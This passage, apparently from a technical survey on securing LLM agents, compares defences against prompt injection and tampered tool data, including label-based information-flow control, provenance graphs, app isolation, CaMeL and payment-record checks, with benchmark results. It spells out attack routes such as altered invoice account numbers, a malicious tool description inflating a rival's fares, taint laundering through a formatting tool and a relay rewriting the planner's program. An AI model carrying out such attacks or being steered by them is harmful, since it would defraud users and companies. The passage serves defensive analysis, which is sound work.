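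The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence of protection against altered values, because the policies in these tests checked only the decision to make a call, not its arguments. A payment with a false account number would have gone through as long as the planner hadn't opened the record. Costa and colleagues mention that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments, but their figures don't show how many more tasks it would block.

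They also labeled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company that doesn't know where the next attack will come from can't choose labels this way. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted and only the description was hidden, so the agent treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. An attacker who could alter an amount on the way to the agent could have caused the same action without breaking any policy.

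Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues excluded all three after reviewing the apparent successes by hand. Their exclusions across all the agents included attacks that change a text without redirecting the agent or leaking anything. Excluding such attacks is fair in a study of hijacked agents, but a polluting tool also produces changed text.

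### Reducing the number of approvals

Many agents already ask their users to approve any action with serious consequences. Kolluri and colleagues argue that labels should be judged against this practice, since they let the agent act without asking whenever the labels satisfy the policy. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policies and labels. The planner must explain why it needs a variable's contents before opening it, and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

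The table shows their results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs. Prudentia's number of approvals is calculated from the 2.9-fold reduction the paper reports.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every serious action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
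| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, the gap between Prudentia and FIDES was larger. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, although Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The count excludes failed tasks, so failing a task that needs approvals lowers the count.

Kolluri and colleagues measured attacks on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, these tasks are close to the best case for hiding data, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, and could do both without reading anything other users had written.

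On AgentDojo, by contrast, the researchers assumed their agents were secure. They used the same policies as Costa and colleagues and assumed a person would refuse any harmful call that reached them.

### What the approving person sees

That assumption is doubtful for altered data. Suppose FIDES stops the invoice payment and asks the company's accountant to approve it. The dialog shows the supplier's name, the sum of €4,800 and an account ending in 7745. The accountant recognises the name, remembers the sum and approves. Everything in the dialog came from the normaliser's record, so the approval has the same weakness as a retry that reads the same false result.

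An attacker can't prevent FIDES or Prudentia from asking for approval, because fixed rules determine when a call needs it. But Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to manipulate the information in the approval dialog, and they leave the dialog's design to future work. They suggest showing the data's labels and origin. In the invoice example this wouldn't be enough, since every payment would have the same label and origin. The dialog would have to show the account number from the invoice reader beside the one from the normaliser or the one the company used last time.

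Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but the person has to catch every false detail in the email in a single review. If the accountant endorses a list of ten invoices and misses one altered account number, the agent makes that payment without asking again.

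The timing of the approval also matters. If the agent's program shows the dialog and a proxy sits between the agent and the payment tool, the proxy can change the account number after the accountant has approved the right one.

### Labels that get lost on the way

Labels protect only as long as they stay with the data. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads an untrusted email that requests a $50,000 transfer. A second tool reformats the text, and the agent then tries to send the result to the finance department. A simple check that the text appears in earlier tool results allows the message because the formatting tool returned that text, even though the content originally came from the email.

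The invoice chain has the same structure. The payment tool receives the account number from the normaliser, so a check that covers only the previous step would not reach the email with the invoice.

Chinaei's system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), records every call and result in a graph and follows the links back to the beginning. It uses five levels of trust, from tool descriptions at the bottom, through untrusted tools, trusted tools and the user, to the operator's instructions at the top. The trust of a call c is the minimum over everything it depends on:

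trust(c) = min τ(u), taken over all data u from which c descends

where τ(u) is the level of u. The email lowers the trust of the formatted text and of every later call that uses it, so ARM blocks the message.

ARM can also give separate trust levels to the fields of one result. In another example, a contact record has a trusted name but an email address that came from outside. The simple check treats the record as a whole and allows a message to the attacker's address, while ARM blocks the message. This works only if a developer has told ARM which fields to distrust.

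The paper's title refers to a different problem, in which a refusal reveals information. An agent tries to read a protected file, learns from the refusal that the file exists, and tells the attacker. To prevent this, ARM blocks the call that follows a refusal, so it will sometimes block a harmless call.

ARM stopped all three of Chinaei's attacks, taking under a millisecond per decision, while the simple check stopped none. Chinaei wrote each attack to show a particular advantage of the graph, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would help. The simple check is much weaker than FIDES, as Chinaei makes clear. FIDES's rule would have kept the formatted text untrusted because one of its inputs was untrusted.

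Still, both systems can lose track of data. ARM needs a list of the inputs to each call, and gives a call with no recorded inputs the highest level of trust. If the list omits the email, ARM treats the call as safer than it is. FIDES needs to know which stored data each tool may read and change. Suppose the normaliser saves the account number in a database without the developer's knowledge, and another tool reads it the next day. FIDES will treat the number as trusted unless the developer has labelled that database as untrusted.

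The opposite problem is that trust levels never rise, and in a long chain almost everything eventually depends on something untrusted. Chinaei would like to let a reliable program check values and raise their trust levels, but leaves open how to do this safely. The program would have to run outside the model so that an attacker can't manipulate it into giving a wrong answer.

### Keeping tools apart

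Isolation limits which data a malicious tool can reach. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own model, memory and process. A central hub receives the user's request, picks an app and sends it the data it needs. If one app needs help from another, its request must go through the hub in a fixed format, and the user must agree. Ordinary code rather than a model forwards these messages, so persuasive text can't redirect them.

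One test of IsolateGPT compares fares from two taxi apps. The description of the malicious app, Quick Ride, contains an instruction to add $10 to every fare from its rival, Metro Hail. In an ordinary system, both descriptions are in the same context and the model follows the instruction. In IsolateGPT, only Quick Ride's model receives the instruction, and that model never handles Metro Hail's fare. A separate model with no app attached compares the two results.

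Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended benchmark, using GPT-4. On average, 20.2% succeeded against a system without isolation. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and each of those dialogs contained a warning. How many of these attacks would succeed depends on how many users click past the warning.

IsolateGPT's drawbacks were small compared with those of FIDES. It gave correct final answers as often as the system without isolation, with 95% correct on tasks that required several apps to work together. About three quarters of requests took less than 30% longer. Users also had to re-enter some details. In one test, the system without isolation booked a flight and passed the user's heart condition to the travel app, whereas IsolateGPT asked before sharing anything, and the travel app then had to request what it needed.

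Isolation would keep the normaliser away from the company's letters and customer data, but it wouldn't protect the account number, which the normaliser needs. IsolateGPT checks that a message has the right format, and the false number would pass that check. Similarly, Quick Ride can't change Metro Hail's fare but can still report a false fare of its own. Wu and colleagues leave attacks within a single app out of scope. Isolation also doesn't help much when an attacker offers a tool that has a plausible reason to handle another tool's result, as Li and Liao's tests showed with a tool for adding tax and tips to taxi fares.

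### Prompt-based defences and CaMeL against a relay

A relay can rewrite the planner's own output, which all of these designs trust. Luo and colleagues tested this attack using AgentDojo and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides CaMeL, they tested two prompt-based defences. Delimiters mark where outside data begins and ends, and the sandwich defence repeats the user's instructions after the data. The table gives percentages, and the completion rate in the first row is for an agent not under attack.

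| Defence | Attack success, all areas | Attack success, banking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 81.2 | 87.2 |
| Delimiters | 52.9 | 79.9 | 71.9 |
| Repeated instructions | 52.0 | 81.2 | 69.1 |
| CaMeL | 50.1 | 75.8 | 37.9 |

None of the three made much difference in banking, the area closest to the invoice example. With CaMeL, the agent completed no travel tasks.

Delimiters and repeated instructions help a model ignore commands in the data it reads, but the relay doesn't give the model any commands. It is therefore surprising that these defences reduced the attack's success at all outside banking. Luo and colleagues don't explain the reduction, but the different prompts may have led the agent to make fewer calls that the relay could use.

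CaMeL did better at first, holding the attack's success rate to 14.5%, because the relay was adding separate tool calls and CaMeL runs only its program. Luo and colleagues then had the relay put the harmful action into the program itself, and the success rate rose to 50.1%. CaMeL assumes the program faithfully translates the user's request, so if the relay writes part of it, CaMeL treats the attacker's step like the user's. Tracking the source of each value doesn't reveal the difference. FIDES also trusts its planner, so it would probably have the same weakness, though Luo and colleagues didn't test it.

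CaMeL is designed for cases where an attacker controls some of the data but the planner's output arrives intact. The second condition doesn't hold with the relay, so these figures shouldn't count as a failure of CaMeL at what it was designed to do. Only something like sign-c or a direct connection to the provider can restore that condition.

The task completion rates with a defence come from runs in which the relay was attacking, so comparing them with the 87.2% attributes the attack's damage to the defence. Even with no defence, agents across five models completed only 50.3% of their tasks under one version of the attack. It is also unclear which attack CaMeL's 37.9% refers to, because the paper's table lists it under the adapted attack and the text gives it for the original.

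### Checking against the payment tool's own records

The payment tool is the last program to handle the account number before the money leaves, so a check there covers changes by the normaliser, a proxy or a relay alike. Suppose the tool keeps its own list of suppliers and their accounts. When it receives a call to pay €4,800 to supplier s at account a, it looks up the account R(s) on its list and follows the rule

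pay only if a = R(s), otherwise hold the payment and ask

The account on the list ends in 3301, but the one in the call ends in 7745, so the tool holds the payment. This check works without determining whether anyone changed the number, or who did.

A simpler design leaves the account number out of the call. The agent sends only the supplier's identifier and the sum, and the payment tool looks up the account, so nothing on the path can change the number. An attacker could still change the supplier's identifier, but the money would go to another supplier on the list, which helps only an attacker who is one of those suppliers.

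The other details need their own records. A list of orders can show that the company agreed to pay €4,800, not €48,000. A list of paid invoice numbers keeps the company from paying an invoice twice when an altered result makes it look unpaid.

This kind of check also makes approval more practical. If four of 100 payments go to a new supplier or a changed account, the accountant has to review only those four, instead of all 100 under a strict label policy. For each one, the accountant can call the supplier on a phone number the company already had. The payment tool itself should show the approval dialog, with the account it is about to pay, so that no proxy can change the account number after approval. A match with the list also gives a label system a good reason to treat the account number as trusted, because instructions written in an invoice can't affect a program that only compares two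 numbers.

The list has to be out of the attacker's reach, so neither the normaliser nor the agent may write to it. Someone also has to enter each account correctly. If a fraudster convinces the company that a supplier has changed banks, the false account goes onto the list and will pass every later check.

The AgentDojo and IsolateGPT experiments did not include this kind of check, so they can't show how much it would stop or how often it would delay a legitimate payment. The closest measurement is *AgentDrift*'s comparison of stock risk scores, which caught every change larger than its limit because it had the correct scores to compare with. Many values have no correct record to compare with. If one model's summary leaves out an invoice dispute, the payment tool can't detect the omission unless someone has also entered the dispute in the accounts.
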